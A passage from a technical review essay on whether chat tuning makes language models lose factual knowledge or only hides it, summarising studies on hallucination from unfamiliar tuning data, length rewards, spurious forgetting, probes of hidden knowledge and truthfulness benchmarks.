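These results are evidence against a habit of guessing that affects all questions equally, because the model saw the same number of unknown facts in every condition. They are weaker evidence against a habit that spreads mainly to similar-looking names, which would produce much the same pattern. The test questions also covered only facts the base model knew well, so the experiment did not measure how readily the tuned model makes up answers about subjects it doesn't know.

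### What models do with unfamiliar questions

Kang, Wallace and colleagues (2025) measured this in *Unfamiliar Finetuning Examples Control How Language Models Hallucinate*. They hypothesise that a model learns one response for the tuning questions it cannot answer, and falls back on it for other questions it cannot answer. Formally, the fallback is the distribution of answers P that minimises the total training loss over the unfamiliar examples when P has to be the same for every question, which makes it the best guess possible without seeing the question.

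The researchers tuned Llama 2 7B on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam with options A to D. In one version, the correct answers to the unfamiliar tuning questions were spread evenly over the four letters. In another, half were B and half were C. Both models favoured the right letter on familiar test questions. As the questions became less familiar, the first model's predictions approached an even split over the four letters, while the second model's approached half B and half C. The tuning data differed only in the unfamiliar examples, so these must have determined how the models guessed.

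The same thing happened with TriviaQA questions. The researchers judged how familiar each question was by sampling 12 answers from the few-shot base model and counting the wrong ones. A model tuned on the true answer to every question gave more wrong answers as the questions became less familiar. A second model, tuned with "I don't know" in place of the answers to unfamiliar questions, abstained more often as familiarity fell. A third was tuned with "I don't know" equally often but on random questions, and its rate of abstention did not depend on familiarity. Tuning therefore taught the model when to abstain here only if the "I don't know" examples matched the questions that were unfamiliar to the base model.

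Reinforcement learning produced the same kind of fallback. In one MMLU experiment, a correct answer earned 2 points, and a wrong answer or an abstention lost 3. A random guess among four letters averages 0.25 × 2 − 0.75 × 3 = −1.75 points, which is better than −3 for abstaining. The model guessed on unfamiliar questions. When abstaining carried no penalty, it learned to abstain instead.

This is good evidence for the habit Schulman described, although Kang and colleagues tuned each model for one narrow task, not for general conversation. It also suggests that the habit comes from the examples and rewards developers choose, and that developers can train a different one.

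### The biographies in the FLAME study

Guessing cannot by itself lower an exact-match score on short answers, because the few-shot base model also answers every question, and a wrong answer scores no lower than an abstention. The losses on short answers must therefore have another cause, such as interference. But guessing can lower accuracy in long answers, where the number of facts stated depends on the model and each false one reduces the share that is correct.

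Lin and colleagues began with a pilot study on Llama 2 7B, which they wanted to train to write more accurate biographies. To get training examples better than what the model wrote unaided, they gave the base model relevant documents to draw on, a method called retrieval. They then tuned copies of the model on biographies of 500 people and tested them, without documents, on the 183 people in their test set. The table shows FActScore and the average numbers of right and wrong claims per biography.

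| Version of Llama 2 7B | FActScore | Right claims | Wrong claims |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base, few-shot | 39.1 | 14.4 | 22.0 |
| Base, few-shot, with documents | 55.4 | 18.6 | 15.9 |
| SFT on the base model's own biographies | 37.9 | 13.4 | 21.8 |
| SFT on biographies written with documents | 35.7 | 13.5 | 23.7 |
| DPO, preferring the more accurate of its own biographies | 41.6 | 15.4 | 20.7 |
| DPO, preferring biographies written with documents to its own | 23.5 | 12.7 | 34.9 |

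The biographies written with documents were far more accurate than the model's own, but training the model to imitate them made it less accurate. The difference is only 2.2 points with SFT, which may be due to chance with 183 people, but it is much larger with DPO. When the researchers trained the model to prefer the document-based biographies to its own, it made 34.9 wrong claims per biography instead of 22.0, and slightly fewer right ones. It had learned to write in as much detail as someone with sources, without having any. When both the preferred and the rejected biographies were its own, DPO raised its score above the base model's.

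In the main experiment, Lin and colleagues first tuned Llama 2 70B on 3,200 general instructions with human-written responses from Open Assistant, a public collection of conversations. They then trained it with DPO on pairs of its own responses, using the tuned model to judge which response followed the instruction better. They compared the results with Llama-2-Chat, which Meta had tuned on its own data.

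| Version of Llama 2 70B | FActScore | Right claims | Wrong claims |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base, five example biographies | 53.1 | 15.3 | 13.5 |
| SFT on human responses | 44.7 | 21.1 | 26.8 |
| SFT on the base model's own responses | 48.5 | 19.6 | 20.6 |
| SFT on human responses, then DPO | 42.3 | 24.6 | 35.0 |
| Llama-2-Chat | 33.2 | 23.4 | 43.6 |

Each stage of standard tuning lowered the share of correct claims in the biographies, but the tuned models did not state fewer true facts. Llama-2-Chat made 8.1 more correct claims per biography than the base model, along with 30.1 more incorrect ones. About a fifth of these additional claims were correct, compared with more than half of the base model's claims. This is much more consistent with a model claiming more than it knows than with one that has simply forgotten facts.

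The length of the biographies complicates the comparison, because the base model followed the length of its five examples and might also have made more errors if those examples had been longer. Lin and colleagues did not test this. The objection applies less to the pilot, at least for SFT, because the base model and both SFT versions made between 35 and 37 claims per biography.

### The reward for longer answers

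Preference tuning can encourage unsupported claims even if the tuning data contains no facts written by people. Human and automatic judges tend to prefer long, detailed responses. They often can't tell which details are true, so adding a sentence that is probably false can still raise their rating of a response.

In the 70B experiment, DPO made answers to general instructions 64% longer and biographies 22% longer than they were after SFT alone. A separate model that judged helpfulness preferred the DPO version in 72.9% of comparisons. For Marianne McAndrew, a rarely mentioned person, the DPO version wrote a detailed biography with many false facts, while the SFT version wrote a relatively short biography. Both were mostly right about the better-known Ji Sung.

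The scoring rule affects which claims a model gains by including. In their work on biographies, Kang and colleagues gave 2 points for each true fact and subtracted 3 for each false one. A claim with probability p of being true is then worth 2p − 3(1 − p) points on average, which is positive only if p is above 0.6. Under this rule, a model gains by leaving out anything it is less than 60% sure of. If the reward instead increases with the amount of detail, the model gains by including even very doubtful claims.

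Scoring facts in this way requires a reward model that can recognise false ones, but reward models have gaps in their knowledge too. Kang and colleagues built two reward models from Llama 2 7B. They trained the first on responses from GPT-3.5, some of which contained true facts that the reward model could not check, and it learned to give high scores to unfamiliar claims in general. They trained the second on samples from Llama 2 7B itself, which were usually wrong on unfamiliar subjects, so it learned to give low scores to unfamiliar claims. Models tuned by reinforcement learning with the second reward model stated far fewer false facts in biographies and plot summaries than those tuned with the first, and about as many true ones.

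But longer answers are not always less accurate. On 241 varied factual requests, DPO raised the SFT model's FActScore from 38.6 to 41.6 while making its answers much longer. On another set of 141 requests, the score fell slightly, from 54.4 to 52.9. Lin and colleagues reported the base model's score only for biographies, so it isn't clear whether tuning as a whole lowered accuracy on these other requests. Biographies may be an unusually bad case, because a model can always add another date or job title.

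### How much of the loss unknown facts explain

Facts that are new to the base model seem to explain only part of the loss in accuracy, because tuning the model on its own output did not remove all of it. In the 70B experiment, SFT on human responses lowered FActScore from 53.1 to 44.7. Replacing those responses with the base model's own raised the score to 48.5, and a refined version that kept the human responses for requests that did not call for facts reached 49.5. These versions recovered about half of the 8.4 points lost.

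Tuned models also scored slightly lower in the smaller experiments. Llama 2 7B scored 39.1 before tuning on its own biographies and 37.9 after. In FACT-BENCH, the copy of LLaMA-7B tuned only on known facts scored 33.0% without examples in its prompt, while the base model scored 35.1% with ten.

One possible reason is that a model's own output includes guesses. Nearly half of the claims in the 70B base model's biographies were wrong, so tuning on its responses also rewards some guessing. The tuned version also made more claims, about 40 per biography instead of 29.

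Becker, Kemmler and colleagues (2026), in *Stick to What You Know*, examined guesses in training data that a model writes itself. They tuned Qwen3-4B on 3,468 requests from Open Assistant and compared several ways of preparing the responses. One was the SFT recipe from FLAME. Another, Evidence Rewrite, also started from the base model's own responses but removed claims that Wikipedia did not support.

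The main method, Recall Rewrite, started from the human responses and removed claims that the base model could not recall. A helper model wrote five questions about each claim, and the base model answered each question twice. A claim stayed if at least two questions got a supporting answer and no more than two got a contradicting one. About 79% of the claims that required knowledge passed. The helper model then rewrote the response without the claims that failed, or replaced it with a refusal if too little was left.

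The tuned models wrote about 500 people and about 500 other subjects, roughly half of which have no Wikipedia page. The percentages in the table exclude responses in which a model refused.

| Tuning responses | Other subjects: claims supported | Other subjects: refusals | Biographies: claims supported | Biographies: refusals | Biographies: number of supported claims |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human | 76.6% | 2 | 36.0% | 4 | 5,061 |
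| FLAME recipe | 73.0% | 6 | 34.0% | 6 | 5,066 |
| Evidence Rewrite | 80.1% | 1 | 42.3% | 6 | 3,663 |
| Recall Rewrite | 84.2% | 55 | 56.2% | 252 | 2,561 |

FLAME's recipe did not improve on the human responses. A model with 4 billion weights stores far fewer facts than one with 70 billion, so its own responses probably contained more false claims. Checking them against Wikipedia did help. With Recall Rewrite, the model's claims were the most accurate, but it refused to write half of the biographies and made half as many true claims in total. It also refused too often in a test with questions about invented concepts. It refused 66% of the unanswerable questions, up from 44% with human responses, but the share of its refusals that were justified fell from 79% to 71%.

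Some of this caution could come from the refusals in the rewritten data. Becker and colleagues therefore made three further tuning sets with the same 302 refusals and 1,777 answered requests, and changed only which claims the answers contained. The tuned model refused 214 of the 500 biographies when the tuning answers contained only known claims, 13 when they contained equal numbers of known and unknown claims, and 4 when they contained only unknown claims. The share of supported claims was 51.8%, 39.5% and 39.1%, respectively.

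These runs are the most direct evidence that training on unknown facts teaches a model to answer even when it doesn't know. All three models were trained on the same number of refusals, but only the one whose training answers stayed within the base model's knowledge learned to refuse often. The set with half unknown claims did about as much harm as the set with only unknown claims. But the answers also differed in length, averaging 16.5 claims in the set with only known claims and 12.6 in the set with only unknown ones, and the researchers tested only one base model.

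Becker and colleagues compared tuned models with one another, not with a few-shot base model, so their results do not show how much of the original gap Recall Rewrite would close. They also followed a 7-billion-weight OLMo 3 model through its public tuning stages. After SFT it refused 9 of the 500 biographies, and 30.7% of its claims were supported. After DPO it refused 200, with 45.7% supported, and after a final round of reinforcement learning it refused 229, with 51.8% supported. In Llama 2, by contrast, DPO had made biographies less accurate. Preference tuning can apparently make a model guess more or less, depending on what the developer rewards.

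### False statements that training rewards by accident

Reasoning models can also acquire false beliefs from their own reasoning. In reinforcement learning, the reward usually depends only on the final answer. *LLMs Memorize Their Own Hallucinations During Post-Training* (Atmakuru and Goyal, 2026) gives the example of a model that considers whether Mount Everest is in Arizona, rejects the idea and then answers the question correctly. Rewarding the correct answer makes the entire text more probable, including the false statement about Arizona.

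Researchers trained six open models from the Qwen3 and OLMo families on two sets of questions, one from TriviaQA and one about stories and articles that the models had first studied. They extracted false statements from reasoning that had led to a correct answer, and turned each into a multiple-choice question with the false statement among the options. They then compared how often the model picked each false statement just before the training step that rewarded it and at later points in training. The rate rose by an average of 4.83 percentage points, compared with 0.17 points for false statements about questions not used in training.

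The models memorised false statements they had retracted about as strongly as those they had not. Training that rewarded a false statement also made them less likely to reject it. When "none of the above" was the correct option, they chose it 7.23 percentage points less often after that training.

The effect was larger for hard questions, probably because of how the training method weights rewards. The method compares several responses to the same question and scales each reward by how unusual it is within the group. A correct response receives a weight of about 2.6 if it is the only correct one out of eight, but about 0.4 if seven are correct. Training therefore most strongly reinforces rare correct responses to hard questions, including any false statements in their reasoning.

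Picking a false statement from a list is easier than producing it unprompted, so the rise of 4.83 points does not mean that the models stated these falsehoods that much more often. But Atmakuru and Goyal found that the probability of generating the statements also rose sharply after the training step. Between 27% and 55% of the sentences in reasoning of this kind included a false fact, depending on the model and the questions, so there was plenty to memorise. The models' accuracy on held-out TriviaQA questions still went up by 3.22 points on average over two passes through the training data, so a developer who checked only the final answers would have seen an improvement.

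## The case that the facts survive and only the way of answering changes

Suppose a base model can name the founder of Tangerine Dream, but its chat-tuned version is marked wrong on the same question. Tuning may have overwritten the fact in the weights (*loss*). The weights may still hold the fact even though the model now gives another name (a failure of *access*). Or the model may give the right name in a form the scorer rejects, such as a long sentence where exact match expects two words (a failure of *expression*). A developer has to reteach a lost fact, but a different prompt or a little more training may recover an inaccessible one. Researchers who think the facts survive attribute most of the gap to access and expression.

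Even the strongest models often fail to recall facts they have encoded. In *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?*, Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues (2026) tested 13 models on 2,150 facts from Wikipedia. They counted a fact as encoded if the model could supply it when given the passage leading up to it, either by completing the text or by answering a question. They counted it as known only if the model could also answer four questions without the passage, two of which asked for the subject given the object. GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro encoded 95–98% of the facts but failed to recall 25–33% without thinking. The definitions widen this gap somewhat, because encoding requires only one success and knowledge requires four. The study also doesn't show that chat tuning causes these failures, because it has no matched pairs of base and chat-tuned models.

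### Failed answers after medical tuning

Chen and colleagues compared a model before and after SFT to try to distinguish losing facts from losing access to them or expressing them differently. They tuned the base version of Llama 3.1 8B on MedMCQA, a set of four-option medical exam questions, with example responses that give the correct option and an explanation. Exact match then fell from 65.0% to 44.0% on TriviaQA and from 19.3% to 11.6% on PopQA, a test about mostly obscure subjects, but the score on the non-medical subjects of the multiple-choice test MMLU rose slightly, from 64.8% to 65.5%.

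TriviaQA and MMLU cover different facts, so the researchers also tested the same facts as both open-ended and multiple-choice questions. On a subset of TriviaQA, open-ended accuracy fell from 63.1% to 43.8% after tuning, while multiple-choice accuracy hardly changed. The first token of the correct answer was also the model's top choice almost as often as before, so many of the failures must have occurred after a correct first token.

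The researchers then read 300 wrong answers from the tuned model to questions that the base model had got right. In 77.3% of them, the problem was length or format. For example, one answer began with the correct word but ran on into an explanation. Others named the wrong thing, declined to answer, or were right in substance but worded differently from the accepted answers. With four solved examples in the prompt, the tuned model got 90.0% of the 300 questions right. This is more than the share with length or format problems, so the examples must also have corrected some of the other failures. The tuned model had therefore lost at most a tenth of these facts, and another prompt might recover some of those.

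But this was narrow domain tuning and did not produce a chat model. The model was trained only on exam answers with explanations, so it is unsurprising that it also explained its answers to trivia questions. Developers of chat models use far more varied data and usually add preference tuning. The wording of answers mattered much less on FACT-BENCH, where every prompt contained ten solved examples. The looser scoring rule closed only about a fifth of the average gap there.

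### A repair that keeps the base model's probabilities

Chen and colleagues also propose a way of preventing the damage, called Recall-Anchored Distillation (RAD). During medical tuning, the model also processes 10,000 passages of Wikipedia-style text, from which the researchers removed any that contained test questions or answers. At each position in the second part of a passage, a program compares the tuned model's probabilities p for the next token with the base model's probabilities q. The difference is the Kullback–Leibler divergence

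D = Σ p(token) · log [p(token) / q(token)]

with the sum running over all possible tokens. It is zero if the two models agree, and it grows when the tuned model favours tokens that the base model considers improbable. Training minimises the usual SFT loss plus 1.5 times the average of D, capped at 5 for any one position. The base model costs no extra memory, because the researchers tune only a small set of added weights and can switch them off to get the original probabilities.

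The table shows exact-match scores on TriviaQA, in per cent. "Replay" means ordinary training on the same passages, without the comparison with the base model.

| Starting model | Before tuning | Medical SFT | SFT with replay | SFT with RAD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B (base) | 65.0 | 44.0 | 32.9 | 51.6 |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 33.0 | 23.3 | 16.1 | 23.7 |
| Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct | 30.6 | 1.0 | 3.4 | 9.0 |

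RAD recovered 7.7 of the 21.1 points that Llama had lost on TriviaQA and nearly half of its loss on PopQA, without lowering its medical exam score. It barely helped the larger Qwen model on TriviaQA. Replay made two of the three models worse, so RAD's benefit comes from matching the base model's probabilities rather than from seeing more general text. Kaplan and colleagues' self-distillation works on the same principle.

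The smaller Qwen model shows how misleading exact match can be. Its exact-match score fell to 1.0%, but it still scored 13.6% on a measure that gives partial credit for shared words, and its non-medical MMLU score rose. A few thousand steps of training on exam questions are unlikely to have erased nearly all the trivia it could recall without also lowering its MMLU score.

### Forgetting that further training reverses

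Researchers who study models trained on one task after another use the term *spurious forgetting* for a drop in performance that leaves the knowledge in place. Zheng, Cai and colleagues demonstrated it in *Spurious Forgetting in Continual Learning of Language Models* (2025), using invented biographies to control exactly what the model knew. They pretrained a model on 100,000 fictitious people, taught it to answer questions about them, and then tuned it on 20,000 new people. Within 150 training steps, its accuracy on the original people fell from almost 100% to about 10%.

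To test whether the facts were gone, the researchers retrained the model for one pass on the questions about half of the original data and tested it on the other half. At the 150-step point, this brought accuracy on the untrained half back to nearly 100%, and at the end of the second round of tuning it still reached 96%. One invented person's birthday can't be inferred from another's, so the retraining could only have restored the model's ability to use facts it still held. Freezing the network's lowest layers during tuning prevented part of the drop, raising final accuracy on the old questions from 11% to 44%.

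Palit, Draye and colleagues (2026), in *When Forgetting is not Catastrophic*, worked out how a network could hide its facts in this way. In their simplified model, each subject i has an internal vector

k_i = √α · μ + √(1 − α) · e_i

where μ is a part common to all subjects, e_i is a part specific to that subject, and α sets the size of the common part. When the network trains on new facts, the internal state of every old fact moves at a rate of about −α · δ̄, where δ̄ is the average error signal from the new facts. This movement is the same for all old facts, so the differences that distinguish them survive, but it tilts the output towards the kind of answer that the new facts have. The subject-specific parts also overlap a little, and through them each new fact slightly distorts particular old ones. Kaplan and colleagues' formula for interference contains both effects, because the similarity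 between two subjects' vectors is the sum of a common part and an individual part.

The two effects happen at different speeds. In a small network trained on invented biographies, recall of old facts first collapsed, then partly recovered as the network learned the new facts, then slowly eroded. Subtracting the common shift from the outputs removed the collapse and left only the erosion, which is a real loss that grows with further training.

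Palit and colleagues then tuned OLMo 2 1B, a real pretrained model, on documents that stated new facts. Recall of old facts collapsed. It recovered during the same training run when the new facts concerned invented people with random attributes, but not when they concerned real products and their manufacturers. In both cases, the researchers could restore most of the old facts by removing from the change in each weight matrix the single direction that accounted for most of it. Removing a random direction of the same size had no effect. A model can therefore fail to recall a fact for a whole tuning run even though the fact has not been erased. However, the researchers tested only one small pretrained model and tuned it on statements of fact, not conversations.

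### Knowledge that models hold but do not state

Some facts stay out of reach even after a thousand attempts. Gekhman, Ben David and colleagues (2025), in *Inside-Out*, studied this in tuned versions of Llama 3 8B, Mistral 7B and Gemma 2 9B, using about 1,700 questions on spouses, manufacturers, record labels and authors. They measured knowledge of a fact by whether the model ranks right answers above wrong ones. For a question q and a method S of scoring answers,

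K = (number of pairs in which S(q, right) > S(q, wrong)) / (number of all pairs of a right and a wrong answer)

A K of 1 means every right answer outranks every wrong one. The researchers collected candidates by sampling 1,000 answers per question and added the correct answer if the model had never produced it.

Gekhman and colleagues compared scores based on the model's output probabilities with those of a *probe*, a simple classifier that estimates from the network's internal activations whether an answer is correct. They trained the probe on other questions, so it could not have learned the test answers. It ranked answers better in all twelve combinations of model and question type. On average, the ranking score K was 40% higher with the probe than with the best output-based score, though the difference was 57% for Gemma and 14% for Llama. They call this surplus *hidden knowledge*.

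One question was which company makes the Volvo B58, a bus. B58 is also the name of a BMW engine, and Gemma gave "BMW" a probability of 0.761 and "Volvo" 0.012. Gemma never produced the reference answer, "Volvo Buses", in 1,000 samples. But the probe ranked both "Volvo Buses" and "Volvo" above every wrong answer.

For 56% of the questions, all 1,000 samples were wrong. For 9% of the questions, the model never produced the correct answer, but the probe scored it above every wrong candidate. If these correct answers had been sampled, choosing by the probe would have raised accuracy to 32.0%, compared with 21.2% for greedy decoding and 23.7% when the probe chose among the answers actually sampled.

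All three models were already tuned, and their base versions may have failed to express just as much knowledge, so these results do not show that tuning caused the failure. The experiment does establish that failing to generate an answer, even a thousand times, does not prove that the weights lack it.

### What reinforcement learning brings back

If a tuned model holds facts it does not state, further training might bring them out without teaching it anything new. Fan, Hao and colleagues (2026) report large gains of this sort in *Beyond Math and Code*. Their method, CorVer, raised the TriviaQA score of OLMo-2-13B-Instruct from 68.6% to 81.3% in 100 steps of reinforcement learning. The model's score on Natural Questions, a set of real search queries, rose from 33.6% to 49.0%. All six tuned models in the study improved on all five tests.

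At each step, the OLMo model wrote 16 responses to each of three questions, with brief reasoning before the answer. A correct answer earned 2 points, and a wrong answer, a refusal or an empty answer lost 1. A properly marked answer earned another point. Each sentence also earned a small bonus or penalty based on how often its subject and object appear near each other in Wikipedia. This count is a rough guide to truth. In a manual check, 81% of sentences were correct when the subject and object appeared together at least 20 times, compared with 24% when they never did.

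The training cannot have taught the model the answers, because it covered at most 300 questions, none from TriviaQA, and the model then answered about 2,270 more TriviaQA questions correctly. The improvement could reflect better access to stored facts, but it could also reflect better-formed answers or fewer refusals, since a refusal scored the same as a wrong answer.

Checks on the smaller Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct suggest that CorVer mainly improved the model's access to facts, rather than the form of its answers. CorVer raised its TriviaQA score from 57.8% to 66.2%. Training with the same rewards for format and correctness and the same penalty for refusing, but without the sentence bonuses, raised it to only 59.6%. If tidier answers or fewer refusals explained most of the gain, this version should have gained nearly as much. When a language model graded 300 answers by meaning, accuracy rose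 from 44.0% to 54.3%, as large a gain as under the usual string matching. The researchers did not run these checks on OLMo-2-13B, which had a much larger gain, so its 12.7 points may include more improvement in format. They also did not compare the result with a few-shot base model, which would show whether CorVer made up for a loss in chat tuning or went beyond what the base model could do.

Yang, Zang and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Reasoning*, separate access to facts from answer format more cleanly. They had three tuned models answer without reasoning, and used a language model to judge answers by meaning in both training and testing. They also removed test questions about any fact that appeared in the training data. Reinforcement learning still raised OLMo-2-7B-Instruct from 54.9% to 65.9% on TriviaQA, and the other two models by 6 and 11 points. SFT and DPO usually helped much less.

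The researchers then compared each model before and after training by how often at least one of several samples was right. After training, one or two samples did as well as 16 or 32 had before. With 256 samples, the difference nearly disappeared. Training mostly moved probability towards right answers that the model already gave occasionally. Accuracy on SimpleQA did not improve, probably because the models rarely produced a correct answer to reward.

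In a further experiment, *Reinforcement Learning Improves Traversal of Parametric Knowledge in LLMs* trained Qwen3-8B on obscure facts and tested it on unrelated, well-documented facts that it had failed to recall in three attempts. The model recalled 10.1% of them after reinforcement learning, compared with 0.96% after SFT on the same data. The paper also found that internal activations for plain statements of fact were similar in base and reasoning models, while activations for questions differed, as one would expect if tuning mainly alters how a model handles a question.

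These gains are about as large as many of the gaps between base and tuned models, so knowledge that tuned models have but don't use in their answers could account for such gaps. But the same training might also improve a base model. To show that chat tuning had hidden the facts, researchers would have to find that the tuned model gains more from this training and catches up with the base model.

### What a lower sampling ceiling proves

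The strongest evidence against this view comes from Khalil and Mourad, who found that under an identical prompt the sampling ceiling fell from 0.95 in the base gemma-3-27b to 0.69 in the tuned version. Format is unlikely to have caused the drop, since a program only had to read a number from the output. Khalil and Mourad call this forgetting, but they also write, more cautiously, that the facts become "extremely rare" in the tuned model's output.

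They drew only 8 to 12 samples per question. If each sample has a probability p of being right, and the samples are independent, the chance that all n of them miss is (1 − p)^n:

| Probability of the right answer in one sample | All 10 samples miss | All 128 miss | All 1,000 miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 3% | below 0.1% | below 0.1% |
| 10% | 35% | below 0.1% | below 0.1% |
| 3% | 74% | 2% | below 0.1% |
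| 1% | 90% | 28% | below 0.1% |
| 0.1% | 99% | 88% | 37% |

If a model answers a single question wrong in all ten samples, we can conclude with 95% confidence only that its chance of answering correctly is below about 26%. A model can easily store a fact but produce it only one time in 30, and ten samples will then usually miss it.

Tuned models also tend to give less varied answers, which lowers the chance that at least one of several samples is right, even if the model still ranks the answers in the same order. Suppose a base model gives the right answer 30% of the time and one particular wrong answer 70% of the time, and tuning raises each probability to the fourth power and rescales them to add up to one. The right answer's probability falls to 3.3%. It is still ranked second, but the chance that ten samples all miss it rises from 3% to 72%.

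A model whose answers vary can reach a high ceiling partly by luck, because an area counts as correct if it is within 5% of the true value. Suppose a model has learned only a lake's rough size, and its guesses are spread evenly, on a logarithmic scale, over a twofold range around the truth. Each guess then has about a 14% chance of being marked correct, and ten guesses have a 79% chance of including at least one that is. Some of the base model's ceiling may therefore come from lucky guesses rather than stored facts.

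Less variety cannot fully explain the results, though. In the example above, sharpening leaves the most probable answer unchanged, but gemma-3-27b's most frequent answer was right for far fewer places after tuning, even under the same prompt. Tuning must have changed which answers are most probable. The remedy that worked for Chen and colleagues also seems insufficient here. Even with several solved examples in the prompt and at least 64 samples per item, the tuned weights lowered the model's score on the full task by 0.085.

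Either loss or poor access could change a model's preferences in this way. Yang and colleagues' results show that a model can miss an answer in far more than ten samples and still recover it later. After reinforcement learning, their models correctly answered 6–13% of the questions they had previously got wrong in all 128 samples, although that training did not include the facts. Some of these answers may be lucky guesses, and most of the facts the models still got wrong were probably never in the weights. The facts missing from gemma-3-27b's samples are better candidates for recovery, because its base model could state them. A lower ceiling thus shows only that right answers have become rarer, since tuning may not have erased the facts.

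### Tests that would separate loss from lost access

Because the weights of the Gemma 3 pairs are public, researchers could compute the probability of the correct answer directly instead of relying on samples. For an answer made of several tokens, this is the product of each token's probability given the ones before it. If the tuned model ranks the right area second or third, as in the sharpening example, it has not lost the fact. For areas, the tester would have to add up the probabilities of all the numbers that count as correct. A very low probability would be less conclusive, as the Volvo question shows.

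Drawing several hundred samples per question is simpler and needs no access to probabilities. If the share of questions the tuned model answers correctly at least once rises towards the base model's as the number of samples grows, the tuned model still has most of the facts. Yang and colleagues saw this convergence between tuned models before and after reinforcement learning, but did not test the pretrained base models. The test also needs a count of how often equally varied random guesses would include the correct answer.

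In a recognition test, the model chooses the correct answer from a list or judges whether a proposed answer is true. Such tests can detect a fact that the model never produces, but they are easier than recall because the model can rule out implausible options or may need only a vague association. Calderon and colleagues found, for example, that models were worse at producing answers to reversed questions than to direct ones, but recognised both equally well. The wrong options should therefore be ones the model is likely to choose, such as its own mistaken answers. The base model should take the same test, and only a lower score for the chat-tuned model should count as evidence of loss.

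The most informative test, modelled on Zheng and colleagues' experiment, would be to retrain both versions of gemma-3-27b on the areas of some places, then test them on other places whose areas the base model originally got right. The retraining would have to be short and use only facts that the base model could already recall, to avoid the damage that new facts cause. If the tuned model caught up with the base model on the untrained places, it must have held those facts all along. If it stayed well behind after several kinds of retraining, the better explanation would be that it had lost them.

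## The case that chat-tuned models are as accurate or more truthful

Some chat-tuned models answer more factual questions correctly than the base models they were tuned from. Developers can also teach a model to correct common misconceptions, admit ignorance and reason before it answers, but a trivia test scored by exact match measures little of this.

### Three pairs on two question sets

*Don't Throw Away Your Beams* (Fadeeva, Goloburda and colleagues, 2025) studies ways of estimating how certain a model is, and also reports the accuracy of three matched pairs. The closed-book questions were 2,000 from TriviaQA and 1,490 from Web Questions, a set of short factual questions from 2013. Every model received five solved examples. The table gives the percentage of correct answers. The last two columns combine the tests, weighted by number of questions.

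| Model | TriviaQA, base | TriviaQA, tuned | Web Questions, base | Web Questions, tuned | Both, base | Both, tuned |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 63 | 69 | 47 | 40 | 56 | 57 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 47 | 51 | 33 | 35 | 41 | 44 |
| Qwen 3 8B | 52 | 54 | 48 | 42 | 50 | 49 |

All three tuned models did better on TriviaQA, but two of them did clearly worse on Web Questions. Chance can produce a difference of three or four points in samples of this size, so the two-point gains are weak evidence of improvement. Llama's six-point gain on TriviaQA and seven-point loss on Web Questions are probably both real. Across both tests combined, tuning helped Gemma slightly and made almost no difference to the others.

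The study generally scores a model's greedy answer, which is limited to 20 tokens on these tests. An answer counts as correct if it scores above 0.5 against the reference answer on AlignScore, a neural network that rates how well one text agrees with another. Unlike exact match, this rule doesn't penalise tuned models for their wording, but it may accept a wrong answer that resembles the right one.

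Base models received only the examples, while tuned models also received an instruction to answer briefly. Each version had a prompt that suited it, but the results can't separate the effect of the weights from the effect of the prompt. The instruction was also worded differently for the two tests, which might contribute to the reversal between them.

Other measurements suggest that the two Llama versions are similarly accurate. Yao, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Are Reasoning Models More Prone to Hallucination?*, measured 63.2% on TriviaQA for the base version with three examples. Yang and colleagues measured 63.5% for the tuned version with no examples. The two studies used different language models as judges and different selections of questions.

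Tuned models did much better in these results than on FACT-BENCH, where the base model won in ten of eleven pairs. The tuning recipes are newer, and the tuned models were given an instruction as well as examples, so either could explain the improvement. The largest gains in the study came on a test that supplies the relevant passages, where Qwen 3 8B rose from 47% to 76%. That test measures reading comprehension, so an average over all the study's tests would overstate how well tuned models recall facts.

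### Resistance to popular misconceptions

TruthfulQA has 817 questions, most of them about common misconceptions in areas such as health, law and politics, according to *HalluLens* (2025), a benchmark paper on hallucination. One question is which company makes the objectively best razor for men. *DISCO* (2025), a paper on steering language models, points out that models often answer "Gillette", probably because their training data contain advertising slogans. The correct answer is that there is no objectively best razor.

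A base model repeats popular errors because pretraining rewards it for predicting what people wrote, whether or not it was true. If 70% of the passages that raise a question continue with the same wrong answer, the model minimises its training loss by giving that answer a probability of about 70%, and greedy decoding then selects it every time. A better predictor would reproduce the error more faithfully, which fits the original TruthfulQA finding that larger models tended to be less truthful. The same training helps on ordinary trivia, because the most common answer in the text is usually right.

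Chat tuning can make a model less likely to repeat an error, because contractors write and prefer answers that correct it. InstructGPT gave truthful and informative answers on TruthfulQA about twice as often as GPT-3. OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) reports that the base version of GPT-4 did only slightly better on the test than GPT-3.5, but that GPT-4 did much better than GPT-3.5 after RLHF. OpenAI tested the base version both with and without solved examples.

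These old results come from a single company, but they directly compare a model before and after tuning. The GPT-4 base model had probably been trained on both the misconceptions and their corrections, and RLHF made the corrections more likely answers. RLHF is unlikely to have taught the model hundreds of corrections itself. A model can therefore become more truthful on this test and still get worse at recalling obscure facts, where no common misconception competes with the right answer.

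A model that declines every question in the open-ended version of TruthfulQA says nothing false, so testers also measure how often its answers are informative. The original automatic judge was a version of GPT-3 that is no longer available, and its replacements' scores are not strictly comparable with the old ones. A base model might do better if the examples in its prompt corrected other myths, since the most likely continuation would then be another correction.

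Newer evidence shows that the gain depends on the kind of tuning. Li and Ng (2025), in *The Hallucination Dilemma*, compared six ordinary chat-tuned models with six related models trained to reason at length. They used TruthfulQA, HalluQA (a similar test in Chinese), and HaluEval (in which the model judges which of two answers is correct). The reasoning models made far more errors on all three. Li and Ng did not test base models, so the reasoning models may still have been more truthful than base models.

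### Learning when not to answer

Tuning can also make a model's claims more reliable by teaching it to abstain. For example, Becker and colleagues tested Alibaba's finished model, Qwen3-4B-Instruct, on the same 500 biographies as their own tuned versions of Qwen3-4B. The table compares it with two models that had only plain SFT, one on the Open Assistant conversations and one on Tülu 3, a much larger collection. The last column is calculated from the two before it.

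| Version of Qwen3-4B | Refusals | Claims supported | Number of supported claims | Number of unsupported claims |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alibaba's Instruct model | 243 | 60.5% | 6,100 | about 4,000 |
| SFT on Open Assistant | 4 | 36.0% | 5,061 | about 9,000 |
| SFT on Tülu 3 | 1 | 34.4% | 2,689 | about 5,100 |

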